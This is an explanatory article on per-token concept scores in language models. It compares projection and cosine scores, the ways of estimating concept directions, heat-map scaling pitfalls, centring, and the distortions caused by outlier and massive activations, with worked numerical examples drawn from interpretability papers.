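# Per-token concept scores in language models: what the cosine between a hidden state and a concept direction measures

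## What is a per-token concept score, and how is it computed and displayed?

A per-token concept score is a number expressing how strongly a language model's internal state at one token of a text points towards a concept such as joy, deception or aquariums. Researchers can display the scores as a heat map by colouring each token, usually red for high scores and blue for low ones. How reliably the map shows where the concept occurs depends on what the number measures, and on several choices made in producing the map that readers cannot see from it.

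### Hidden states and directions

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "truthfulness" may become "truth", "ful" and "ness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. The vector for one token after one layer is that token's *hidden state* (many papers say "activation"). A model with 40 layers that reads 100 tokens produces 4,000 hidden states, and a researcher could score any of them. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) recorded the hidden state of every token in about 3,900 documents at a single layer, which produced 26 million vectors.

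Scoring assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) relies on this hypothesis to measure the content of financial texts from a model's hidden states. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among thousands of coordinates, so a concept such as joy doesn't need a coordinate of its own. If the hypothesis holds for joy, hidden states from joyful passages tend to lie further along the joy direction than those from other passages, whether the subject is a wedding or a football match.

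A *concept direction* is a vector that researchers estimate from examples of a concept. The researchers name the vector after the concept themselves, and the estimation procedures return a vector for any set of examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues warned in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) that even a random set of images yields one.

### Estimating a direction

The plainest method is the *difference of means*. A researcher collects texts with the concept and texts without it, runs the model on both piles, averages the hidden states of each pile and subtracts:

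v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average with the concept, m₀ is the average without it, and the double bars mean length, so v has length one. Suppose a toy model has four coordinates. If the averages are (4, 5, 1, 10) and (1, 1, 1, 10), they differ by (3, 4, 0, 0), which has length 5, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The two 10s cancel, as does anything else the averages share. Any difference between the averages stays in the direction, even if it has nothing to do with the concept.

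The concept direction therefore depends on the second pile of texts as much as the first. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling concepts inside language models, builds its contrast for honesty with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. The same statements can follow both instructions. When there is no second pile, Balasubramanian and Feizi's software subtracts a vector of zeros instead. This works only because they have already subtracted the average hidden state of a reference corpus from every hidden state, a step called *centring*, so that zero represents average text.

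With a family of related concepts, each can serve as the contrast for the rest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. According to a summary of the paper on the site bopi-bot, they ran the model on stories labelled with an emotion and averaged the hidden states of each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion e they then computed

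vₑ = mₑ − (average of m over all the emotions)

The average on the right includes e itself, but this doesn't change the direction. With n emotions, the result is (n − 1)/n times the difference between e and the average of the others, so only the length shrinks. The choice of contrast has a larger effect. Subtracting the average removes whatever all the emotional stories have in common, including that they are stories and that they are emotional. A joy direction made this way separates joy from fear and anger, but the subtraction does nothing to separate joy from unemotional text such as a tax form.

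A linear classifier can also provide a concept direction. The researcher trains it to tell the two piles apart, which produces a vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and an offset b. The classifier labels a hidden state h as having the concept when w · h + b is above zero, where the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add up". The hidden states for which this sum is exactly zero form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. The concept direction is w scaled to length one. This direction can differ from the difference of means. If the piles' averages differ in a coordinate that also varies widely within each pile, the classifier can give that coordinate little weight, while the difference of means keeps the whole difference.

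Some methods need few or no labels. *Representation Engineering* mostly pairs up examples, subtracts the hidden states within each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences, the axis along which they vary most. This doesn't determine which end of the axis means "more" of the concept, so the procedure uses labels afterwards to decide. Hazenoot and colleagues have to do the same with the vectors they extract using the Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm from earlier work by other researchers. Without this step, a heat map's colours can be reversed, with honest words in the colour meant for lies. *Representation Engineering* also lists splitting unlabelled hidden states into two clusters, and a method that takes very little compute, subtracting the hidden state of one word from that of its opposite, such as "Love" minus "Hate".

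*Representation Engineering* compared five of these methods on a single concept, the utility of everyday scenarios, in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model. The classifier's direction was the most accurate at picking out the happier scenario, but *steering* with it, which means adding it to the hidden states, had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The difference of means did best over all the paper's tests combined. Results from one concept in one model are weak evidence for a general ranking, but they show that two directions for the same concept can both predict the label well and still affect the model differently. Each direction is also estimated from a finite set of examples, so it has some error.

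### The two formulas

With a direction v of length one and a hidden state h, there are two common scores:

projection score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

cosine score = (h · v) / ‖h‖

The *projection score* measures how far the hidden state extends along the concept direction. It can take any value, positive or negative. The *cosine score* is the projection score divided by the length of the hidden state, so it lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

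In the toy model, token A has the hidden state (3, 4, 0, 12), which we score against the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) found above. The projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 12 = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The hidden state's length is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 = 13. The cosine is therefore 5/13, or 0.385, an angle of about 67 degrees. The 12 in the last coordinate adds nothing to the projection but accounts for most of the length.

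Papers use these definitions loosely, so a reader who wants to compare numbers has to check whether the direction has length one and whether the hidden states were centred. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines its score simply as the dot product with the concept vector. If that vector were the unscaled difference (3, 4, 0, 0), token A's score would have been 25. Centring changes both scores. Balasubramanian and Feizi centre every hidden state because uncentred states share a large component unrelated to content.

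Finally, a reported score may not belong to a single token. Hazenoot and colleagues compute cosines only at the last token of each sentence, then average them over the layers and then over five concept vectors to get one number per sentence. Reducing many token vectors or token scores to one, by taking the last, the mean or the maximum, is called *pooling*. A pooled score can work well even when the individual token scores are unreliable.

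### From text to heat map

To make a heat map, a researcher runs the model on the text, keeps the hidden states, and picks a layer. Layers differ in how clearly they separate a concept, and each has its own space, so a direction estimated at layer 15 should be compared with hidden states from layer 15. In one type of figure, *Representation Engineering* shows every layer in a grid, with a coloured block for each layer and token. To get a single number per token for its lie detector, it flips the sign of the honesty scores and adds them up over the middle 20 layers, where reading had worked best.

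After that comes the colour scale, where most of the damage happens. Plotting code often stretches the scale to fit the data, so that the lowest score in the text gets the palest colour and the highest gets the darkest. Suppose a researcher scores four tokens from a bus timetable and four from a birthday letter against a direction for joy, and stretches each text to its own minimum and maximum:

| | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | 4th token |
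|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus timetable, cosine score | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Birthday letter, cosine score | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Colour value for either text | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The two heat maps are identical. The timetable now has a deep red token, so a reader who sees only the colours will find joy in it and will probably think of a reason why that word is joyful. The same happens with a text whose scores are all negative. If they run from −0.30 to −0.10, the token at −0.10 is the darkest. On a stretched scale, the highest score in a text always gets the darkest colour, so every text appears to contain the concept somewhere unless its scores are all equal.

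Scaling scores by the largest absolute value in each text helps by keeping zero at its neutral colour, but the strongest token still gets the full colour, however weak its score is. Code on Hugging Face that appears to be a copy of the text-plotting code from SHAP, a library that attributes a model's output to parts of its input, scales token colours this way.

Using the same colour range for every text avoids this problem. Treescope's *text_on_color*, a function for printing text on a coloured background, uses a range from −1 to 1 unless the user changes it. On that scale the timetable is almost white. But the scale also hides small differences in every text, including ones that might matter. A sensible compromise is to take the range once from a body of ordinary text, use it for every figure and print the numbers in a legend. Hazenoot and colleagues also stretch scores for display, but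 they do so over a whole portion of their dataset rather than sentence by sentence, and they set their decision threshold on the raw scores. Any count or comparison should also start from the raw scores.

Smoothing and clipping can make a map easier to read. Smoothing replaces each score with an average over neighbouring tokens. With a window of three, the scores 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0 become 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, so one strongly marked token becomes three weakly marked ones. Clipping sets every score beyond a limit to that limit, so that a single extreme token doesn't make the others look pale. With a limit of 0.3, scores of 0.3 and 0.9 get the same red. Neither method is wrong, but a figure that uses them should include the window size and the limit.

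### Why the coloured word may be the wrong word

Even when the color scale isn't misleading, a red token means only that the hidden state at that position scored high, and that hidden state contains information about more than the word printed there. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between positions. In a model that writes from left to right, attention copies information only forward, so a token's hidden state can include information from any earlier token but not from later ones.

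Goldberg and colleagues give a simplified formula for what this does to concept scores. They take an idealised attention head, one of the units that do the copying, which reads and writes only along the concept direction. As their group's web page at DebugML explains it, each token keeps its current score and receives an attention-weighted update from the other tokens:

new score of token i = sᵢ + λ × (sum over j of αᵢⱼ sⱼ)

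The weights αᵢⱼ add up to one and give the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, and λ is the strength of the head. Suppose that in the sentence "The funeral is on Tuesday", "funeral" has a score of 5 on a direction for grief and every other token has 0. If 80% of the attention from "Tuesday" goes to "funeral" and λ is 0.5, then after one layer "Tuesday" has a score of 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2, although the word itself has nothing to do with grief. Real heads are more complicated, but scores do leak between tokens, which is why Goldberg and colleagues took tokens representing the absence of a concept only from samples that did not contain it anywhere.

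Much of the field depends on a token's hidden state carrying information from earlier tokens. To read a concept from a whole passage, *Representation Engineering* places the passage in a template that ends with a phrase such as "The amount of happiness is", with the next word still missing, and by default scores the last token. That token may be "is", so the score can reflect the passage only if the hidden state there holds more than the word itself.

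One of the paper's examples shows how hard this makes it to interpret a heat map. The lie detector marked the phrases "say that I did better" and "too high that it would raise suspicion" in answers about a student tempted to misreport a grade. The paper takes this as a sign that the detector also responds to a model's speculation about the consequences of lying. That may be right, but the word "lie" appears a little earlier in both sentences, and carry-over from that word would colour the same phrases.

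### Where the method came from

In a 2018 machine-learning conference paper, Kim and colleagues studied image classifiers. They collected examples of a concept (in some experiments only 30 pictures from a search engine), trained a linear classifier to tell them from random pictures, and named the resulting direction a *concept activation vector*. They mainly used it to measure how much a concept affects a prediction, for instance whether a small shift towards "striped" makes the network more confident that it sees a zebra. To check the vectors, they also sorted pictures by cosine similarity to them. Among striped images, those closest to the "CEO" vector were pinstripes. This similarity is the same cosine score, computed for a whole picture instead of for each token.

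*Representation Engineering* applied the idea to language models token by token and layer by layer. It calls the resulting grids of coloured blocks "scans", a term borrowed from brain imaging. The first scans covered the first 40 tokens of two answers from a Vicuna model with 33 billion parameters. In one answer the model admitted copying homework, and in the other it denied a murder. The dishonesty scores were much higher for the denial. The forum post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* objected that, for reading a model, the method does about the same thing as an ordinary linear classifier, which was well known long before, though it acknowledged that the classifier may need more examples. The comparison on utility supports the objection, since the classifier was the most accurate method there.

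The two papers also used different scores. Kim and colleagues sorted by cosine, while *Representation Engineering* used the dot product. Later work has not settled on either. Hazenoot and colleagues compute cosines, but Goldberg and colleagues use dot products, as do Balasubramanian and Feizi.

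## Does it matter whether the score is a cosine or a projection?

The choice can change which of two tokens scores higher. Token A in the toy model has the hidden state (3, 4, 0, 12), and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). Its projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and its length is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, so its cosine is about 0.38. Token B, from the same text, has the hidden state (1.2, 1.6, 1.5, 0). Its projection is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 and its length is √(1.44 + 2.56 + 2.25) = 2.5, so its cosine is 0.8. Token A therefore scores higher by projection, but lower by cosine.

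| | Projection score | Length | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 13 | 0.385 |
| Token B | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

A is darker than B in a heat map of projections but lighter in a heat map of cosines. Both rankings are correct because projections and cosines measure different things. A's hidden state extends two and a half times as far along the concept direction as B's, but its component perpendicular to that direction is larger by an even greater factor. The squared cosine is the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies along the concept direction, which is 15% for A and 64% for B.

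The projection is the hidden state's length times the cosine, so the two measures can rank a pair of tokens with positive scores differently only if the tokens' hidden states differ in length. How much the choice matters therefore depends on how much lengths vary and on whether a hidden state's length affects what the model does.

### What the next layer receives

The main argument for the cosine is that the parts of a layer that do the computing don't receive the hidden state itself. They receive a rescaled copy. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the formula for RMSNorm, the rescaling step in most current models:

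RMSNorm(h) = √d × (h / ‖h‖) ⊙ g

Here d is the number of coordinates, g is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ means "multiply coordinate by coordinate". If all the weights are 1, the projection of the rescaled state is √d times the cosine. In the toy model √d is 2, so the next layer receives a concept component of 0.77 from A and 1.6 from B. Real weights are not all 1, so the ordinary cosine is an approximation. Naihin and Stambler suggest multiplying the hidden state by g before taking the cosine, but they have not tried it.

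Length still has an effect across later layers, because each layer adds its output to the original hidden state, not to the rescaled copy. An output of length 1 can turn B's hidden state by up to 24 degrees but A's by at most 4. A long hidden state therefore keeps its direction through more of the later layers.

Naihin and Stambler measured the effects of direction and length in Qwen3-8B. For 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts, they gave one token's hidden state either the direction or the length of the other's. Swapping directions changed the model's next-token predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, depending on the layer. This comparison favors direction, because swapping it replaces everything the hidden state contained. A second test compared the effect of a random direction with that of multiplying the length by factors from 0.5 to 5. Direction still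 had the larger effect, but only by a factor of 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27.

Naihin and Stambler's most relevant experiment compared the two scores token by token. They took directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break hidden states down into a large set of directions. For each direction, they removed its component from a token's hidden state, measured how much the predictions changed, and checked which score correlated better with the size of the change. The cosine did better for about 44% of the directions at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. If anything, the test favours the projection, since the removed component is exactly as long as the projection. They also built pairs like A and B, in which one token's hidden state is short and well aligned with the direction and the other's is long and poorly aligned. In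 deep layers, removing the direction had the larger effect at the well-aligned token for about 90% of the directions.

I would not treat this as a general rule. Among tokens whose hidden states had similar lengths, the cosine's success rate fell to between 40% and 70%, as expected, because the two scores nearly agree there. In three models with LayerNorm, an older rescaling step that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, the success rate fell from about 90% in shallow layers to 40–57% in deep ones. A large effect on the next word is also different from the presence of a concept, since a hidden state can represent joy strongly at a point where the next word is bound to be "of".

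### What the cosine loses

Suppose the model adds unrelated content to token B, so that its last coordinate goes from 0 to 6. The projection is still 2, but the length rises to 6.5 and the cosine drops from 0.8 to 0.31. On a heat map of cosines, the concept seems to fade, although its component hasn't changed. The added content might be grammar or subject matter, or it might sit in one of the few coordinates whose huge values dominate the length in many models. The drop describes what the next layer receives. It is misleading only if the reader thinks it means the concept has become weaker at that token.

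Very short vectors cause the opposite error. *Res²CLIP* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in images, subtracts the content that an image shares with reference images and scores what remains. In a normal region, almost nothing remains except noise. The cosine divides by the tiny length of that remainder, which turns the noise into a high score, so the paper uses the projection. Centred hidden states can have the same problem. A token whose centred state is (0.03, 0.04, 0, 0) has a projection of only 0.05 but the maximum cosine of 1. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so few should come that close to the average, and the problem is probably smaller in language models than in defect detection.

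### Does the length carry information about the concept?

The cosine divides by the hidden state's length, which would discard evidence if longer hidden states were more likely to contain the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this with seven models and four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear classifiers, one on the raw hidden states, one on the same states scaled to length one, and one on the length alone. The table gives the three accuracies as percentages, in that order.

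| | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |
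| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |

Scaling to length one never changes the accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and classifiers given only the length never exceed 57.9%. Naihin and Stambler found that sentiment was the only one of eight tasks on which their recommended cosine-based autoencoder did worse than the standard one, and they suspected that length carries information about sentiment. The length-only classifiers scored between 45% and 55% on the two sentiment datasets, which does not support their suspicion.

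The result is weaker evidence about heat maps than it seems. Aparin and Gaintseva don't state which token their classifiers used, but they estimated their concept directions from the last token of each prompt, so the classifiers probably used that token too. If so, the experiment compares texts using one hidden state from each, always from the same kind of position, and can't settle how to compare two tokens within one text.

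Their own measurements show why the position matters. They report how far lengths vary as the standard deviation divided by the mean, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 7.2% | 8.0% | 52.7% |
| Every token of the prompt | 478.8% | 140.0% | 99.6% |
| Tokens the model generates | 11.0% | 12.5% | 21.1% |

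At the last prompt token, the lengths of the hidden states barely vary in the Llama and Qwen models. Scaling every state to length one is then close to dividing them all by the same number, which is unlikely to hurt a classifier. Gemma is a better test because its lengths vary by half their mean, and its accuracies with and without scaling are also within a point of each other. But Gemma's classifiers were the weakest, so there was less accuracy to lose.

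Hidden-state lengths vary enormously across all the tokens of a prompt. Much of the variation comes from the first token, which in Llama and Qwen models has a far longer hidden state than the rest. If 99 tokens have length 1 and the first has length 100, the standard deviation is 495% of the mean. The first token can have the highest projection in a heat map just because of its length, so researchers should leave it out. Among generated tokens, lengths in these two models vary by only 11–13%. If one token's length is 12% above the mean and another's is 12% below, ranking by cosine and ranking by projection can disagree only if the projections differ by less than about 27%. Tokens A and B, whose lengths differ by a factor of five, are an extreme case for generated text. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, is an exception, and its lengths vary by 90% among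 generated tokens.

Classifier accuracy also can't show whether the model uses the length. To test this, Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models, rotating each hidden state until its cosine with the concept direction reached a fixed value and then multiplying its length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, the average change on the concept tasks differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. The damage to fluency differed much more. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 152 times its normal value at the original length and 84 times its normal value when the length was multiplied by 1.2. This is better evidence for the cosine than classifier accuracy, because steering acts on every token, but the experiment tested only small changes in length, not a factor of five.

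### Which score suits which comparison

**Within a text,** all the scores come from one layer of one model, so the units are the same and projections can be compared directly. The projection is suited to finding where the concept component is largest, and the cosine to finding where the concept makes up most of what the next layer receives, especially deep in a model with RMSNorm. Computing both takes almost no extra work, and where they disagree, the hidden state's length explains why. Naihin and Stambler's autoencoder uses a blend, the cosine multiplied by the length to the power a, which is the cosine at a = 0 and the projection at a = 1. When they trained a single value of a for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, it settled near 0.26. At that value B still scores higher than A, by 1.02 to 0.75, and the order flips at about a = 0.44. But they trained the network to reconstruct whole hidden states,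 so we can't infer the best exponent for a heat map from theirs.

Raw projections are misleading when compared between layers. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains that each layer adds its output without rescaling the total, so hidden states get longer with depth, and the paper compares angles for this reason. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states typically have a length of about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27, so a projection of 20 would be a cosine of 0.34 at layer 9 and 0.05 at layer 27. Adding up dot products over several layers, as *Representation Engineering* did for its lie detector, gives the deeper layers more weight unless something corrects for the growth in length.

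There is a correction that doesn't require giving up the projection:

score = (h · v) / (average length of the hidden states at that layer)

Every token in a layer gets the same divisor, so the order of the scores and the ratios between them don't change. If A and B were the whole reference text, the average length would be 7.75 and their scores would be 0.65 and 0.26. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also scales its steering vector by the average length at the layer, but its scores are plain dot products. The average should come from a fixed body of ordinary text, excluding first tokens, because the long token in the example above would nearly double it. Unlike a cosine, this score can exceed 1.

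Raw projections can't be compared between models without accounting for scale, because hidden states vary much more in some models than in others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this variation among texts with the same label. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. A difference of 5 in projection would therefore be very large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model.

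The cosine removes the difference in scale. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses it instead of the projection to put directions found by different methods on one scale. But equal cosines in two models needn't mean equal amounts of a concept, because the rest of the hidden state may differ greatly between them. Sadeghi and Becker set their steering strength as a share of each hidden state's length, and still used shares a tenth as large for Gemma as for the other two models.

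It is safer to compare models by how well the scores separate examples within each model. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change it. With plain dot products as scores, Sadeghi and Becker's best directions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples in all three models.

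## Why can a score be high when the concept is absent?

A token unrelated to the concept can still score high for two reasons. The hidden states of unrelated tokens share a large component, and in many models a few coordinates have values far larger than the rest. Both effects are systematic, so averaging scores over more text doesn't remove them.

### The shared average

If hidden states pointed in all directions equally often, their average over a large body of text would be close to zero. Instead, as *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) explains, they sit to one side of zero, offset in a consistent direction. A hidden state h is then the average μ plus a part t that is specific to the token, and its projection on a concept direction v splits in the same way:

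h · v = μ · v + t · v

The first term is the same for every token in every text. Unless the concept direction is perpendicular to the average hidden state, this term either raises every score or lowers every score.

Suppose the average hidden state has length 10 and a dot product of 3 with the concept direction. Each token's hidden state is this average plus a part of its own, which has length 5 and is perpendicular to the average. The token's own part adds 1 to the dot product when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Every hidden state then has length √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.18.

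| | Projection score | Length | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, before centring | 4 | 11.18 | 0.358 |
| Concept absent, before centring | 3 | 11.18 | 0.268 |
| Concept present, after centring | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Concept absent, after centring | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Before centring, the token without the concept scores 0.268, three quarters of the score of the token with it, and a reader would probably take this for a weak presence of the concept. If the average's dot product were −3 instead, the token with the concept would score −0.179 and the token without it −0.268, so both would be blue.

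Centring subtracts the same 3 from every projection, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can change the ranking of cosines. Suppose the token-specific part has length 1 for the token without the concept and length 12 for the token with it. Before centring, their cosines are 3/10.05 = 0.30 and 4/15.62 = 0.26, so the token without the concept scores higher. After centring, the cosines are 0 and 0.08, which reverses the order.

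A difference of means does not avoid the problem. Any constant offset cancels out of the direction, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out, but the scored hidden state still contains the average μ, and the direction can still overlap with it. Suppose the texts with the concept contain 3% more of μ than the texts without it, so that the two groups' means differ by 0.3 along μ. If the means also differ by 0.95 at right angles to μ, the direction's dot product with μ is 3, as in the example.

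The size of the shared part depends on the model. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, sorted hidden states from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open model, into clusters and compared the clusters' centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.362, and centring (subtracting the average) reduced it to 0.002. In an image model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. The drop to near zero is expected, because vectors that average to zero have an average cosine close to zero, but the original values show how similar unrelated clusters look without centring. They compare the clusters to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

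### A few coordinates that outweigh the rest

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, gave the first full account of how single coordinates distort cosine similarity. The cosine of two hidden states is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four early language models with 768-coordinate hidden states. They then deleted the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

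| | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation explained without that coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% | 15.0% |

The first two columns of numbers show that one coordinate can account for much of the shared average. The last two show that the values of such coordinates also determine which tokens look alike in these layers, because they vary so much from token to token. If a coordinate had the same huge value at every token, it would only add a constant to the cosines, without changing their order. Removing a single coordinate from BERT makes its list of similar pairs almost unrelated to the original list. In Word2Vec,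 an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, removing the top coordinate changes almost nothing.

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In a hidden state with these typical values, the other 767 coordinates have a combined length of about 21. If a unit-length concept direction gives the large coordinate a weight of only 0.1, that coordinate adds 18 to the projection and 0.10 to the cosine, whatever the token means. The other coordinates together could add at most 0.12, and only if they lined up perfectly with the direction.

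An outlier dimension can also dominate the concept direction. If a coordinate averages 1,010 in texts with the concept and 1,000 in texts without it, subtracting the averages leaves 10, which may exceed the differences in all the other coordinates combined. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for negation from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. In the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, one coordinate accounted for 84% to 93% of each direction's squared length. A heat map made with such a direction would show little except that coordinate.

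The same coordinate made the four languages' directions look almost identical in the 4-billion-parameter model, where their average cosine fell from 0.960 to 0.643 when Nguyen and colleagues set the coordinate to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.540 to 0.642, because the coordinate made up half of one direction and almost nothing of another. An outlier dimension can therefore make directions look less alike than they are, as well as more alike. This coordinate also seems to have had no part in negation. Removing it from the direction used to steer the models changed the rate at which translations gained or lost a "not" by less than one percentage point on average. The Qwen and Llama models they tested had no comparable coordinate, and the same correction changed their cosines by at most 0.002.

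Per-token scores in Gemma 3 have the same problem. In July 2026, researchers replicated an experiment on whether a model represents a word that it has been told to think about while copying out an unrelated sentence. They computed a cosine at every token of the answer in 14 open models and averaged over the tokens. Even after averaging, the Gemma 3 results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the response tokens. The correction wasn't necessary for the Qwen3 and Tulu 3 models. Code that worked on Qwen can therefore produce bad heat maps on Gemma.

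### Huge values at particular tokens

Timkey and van Schijndel found that their outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the extreme form of this in newer models. A *massive activation* is the value of one coordinate at one token that exceeds 100 and is roughly a thousand or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values the model holds for a short sentence at one layer. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

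Massive activations differ from outlier features, the name earlier researchers gave to coordinates that are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier features in LLaMA2-7B, and none was in a coordinate with massive activations.

The values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. A token with both values has a hidden state about 2,970 long, and its cosine with any concept direction is close to

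0.86a − 0.51b

where a and b are the direction's weights on the two coordinates. The rest of the hidden state, including anything that represents the concept, barely affects the result. With weights of a few hundredths, the cosine is near zero and the token looks neutral. The projection errs the other way, since a weight of 0.02 on the first coordinate alone adds 51 to it.

Leaving out the first token is not always enough. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, but LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mixtral-8x7B at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that adding a special start-of-text token moves Mistral-7B's massive activations from the first full stop to the start of the text. It is safer to leave out every token whose hidden state is many times longer than the median.

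Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses these values as constants. When they set the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where the values first appear, average accuracy on five tests dropped from 69% to 37%. Replacing the values with their averages had no effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that the constants are at the first token because it is the only one the model uses at every step of a text, and at punctuation because overwriting those tokens loses little meaning. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the values appear abruptly at one layer, where the part that processes each token separately amplifies the affected token to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others.

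Newer models may still have massive activations. Sun and colleagues prevented them by training models with explicit constants built into the attention mechanism. But *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead added a protected channel for the model's answer, in models of 160 and 290 million parameters, and the same kind of outlier appeared inside the channel. The size of these activations also varies widely among existing models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

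### Centring and the choice of reference text

The common corrections all change either a stored copy of the hidden states or the concept direction, not the model itself. They therefore can't break the model the way setting massive activations to zero did. They can, however, remove evidence of the concept.

Centring removes whatever the reference text has in common, which may include the concept. In the worked example, the average comes from text without the concept. If half the tokens of the reference text expressed it, the average's dot product with the direction would be 3.5, and the centred projections would be 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. After centring, a score of zero means that a token has as much of the concept as the reference text has on average, so a blue (negative) token in a heat map for joy may come from a plain sentence scored against cheerful reference text.

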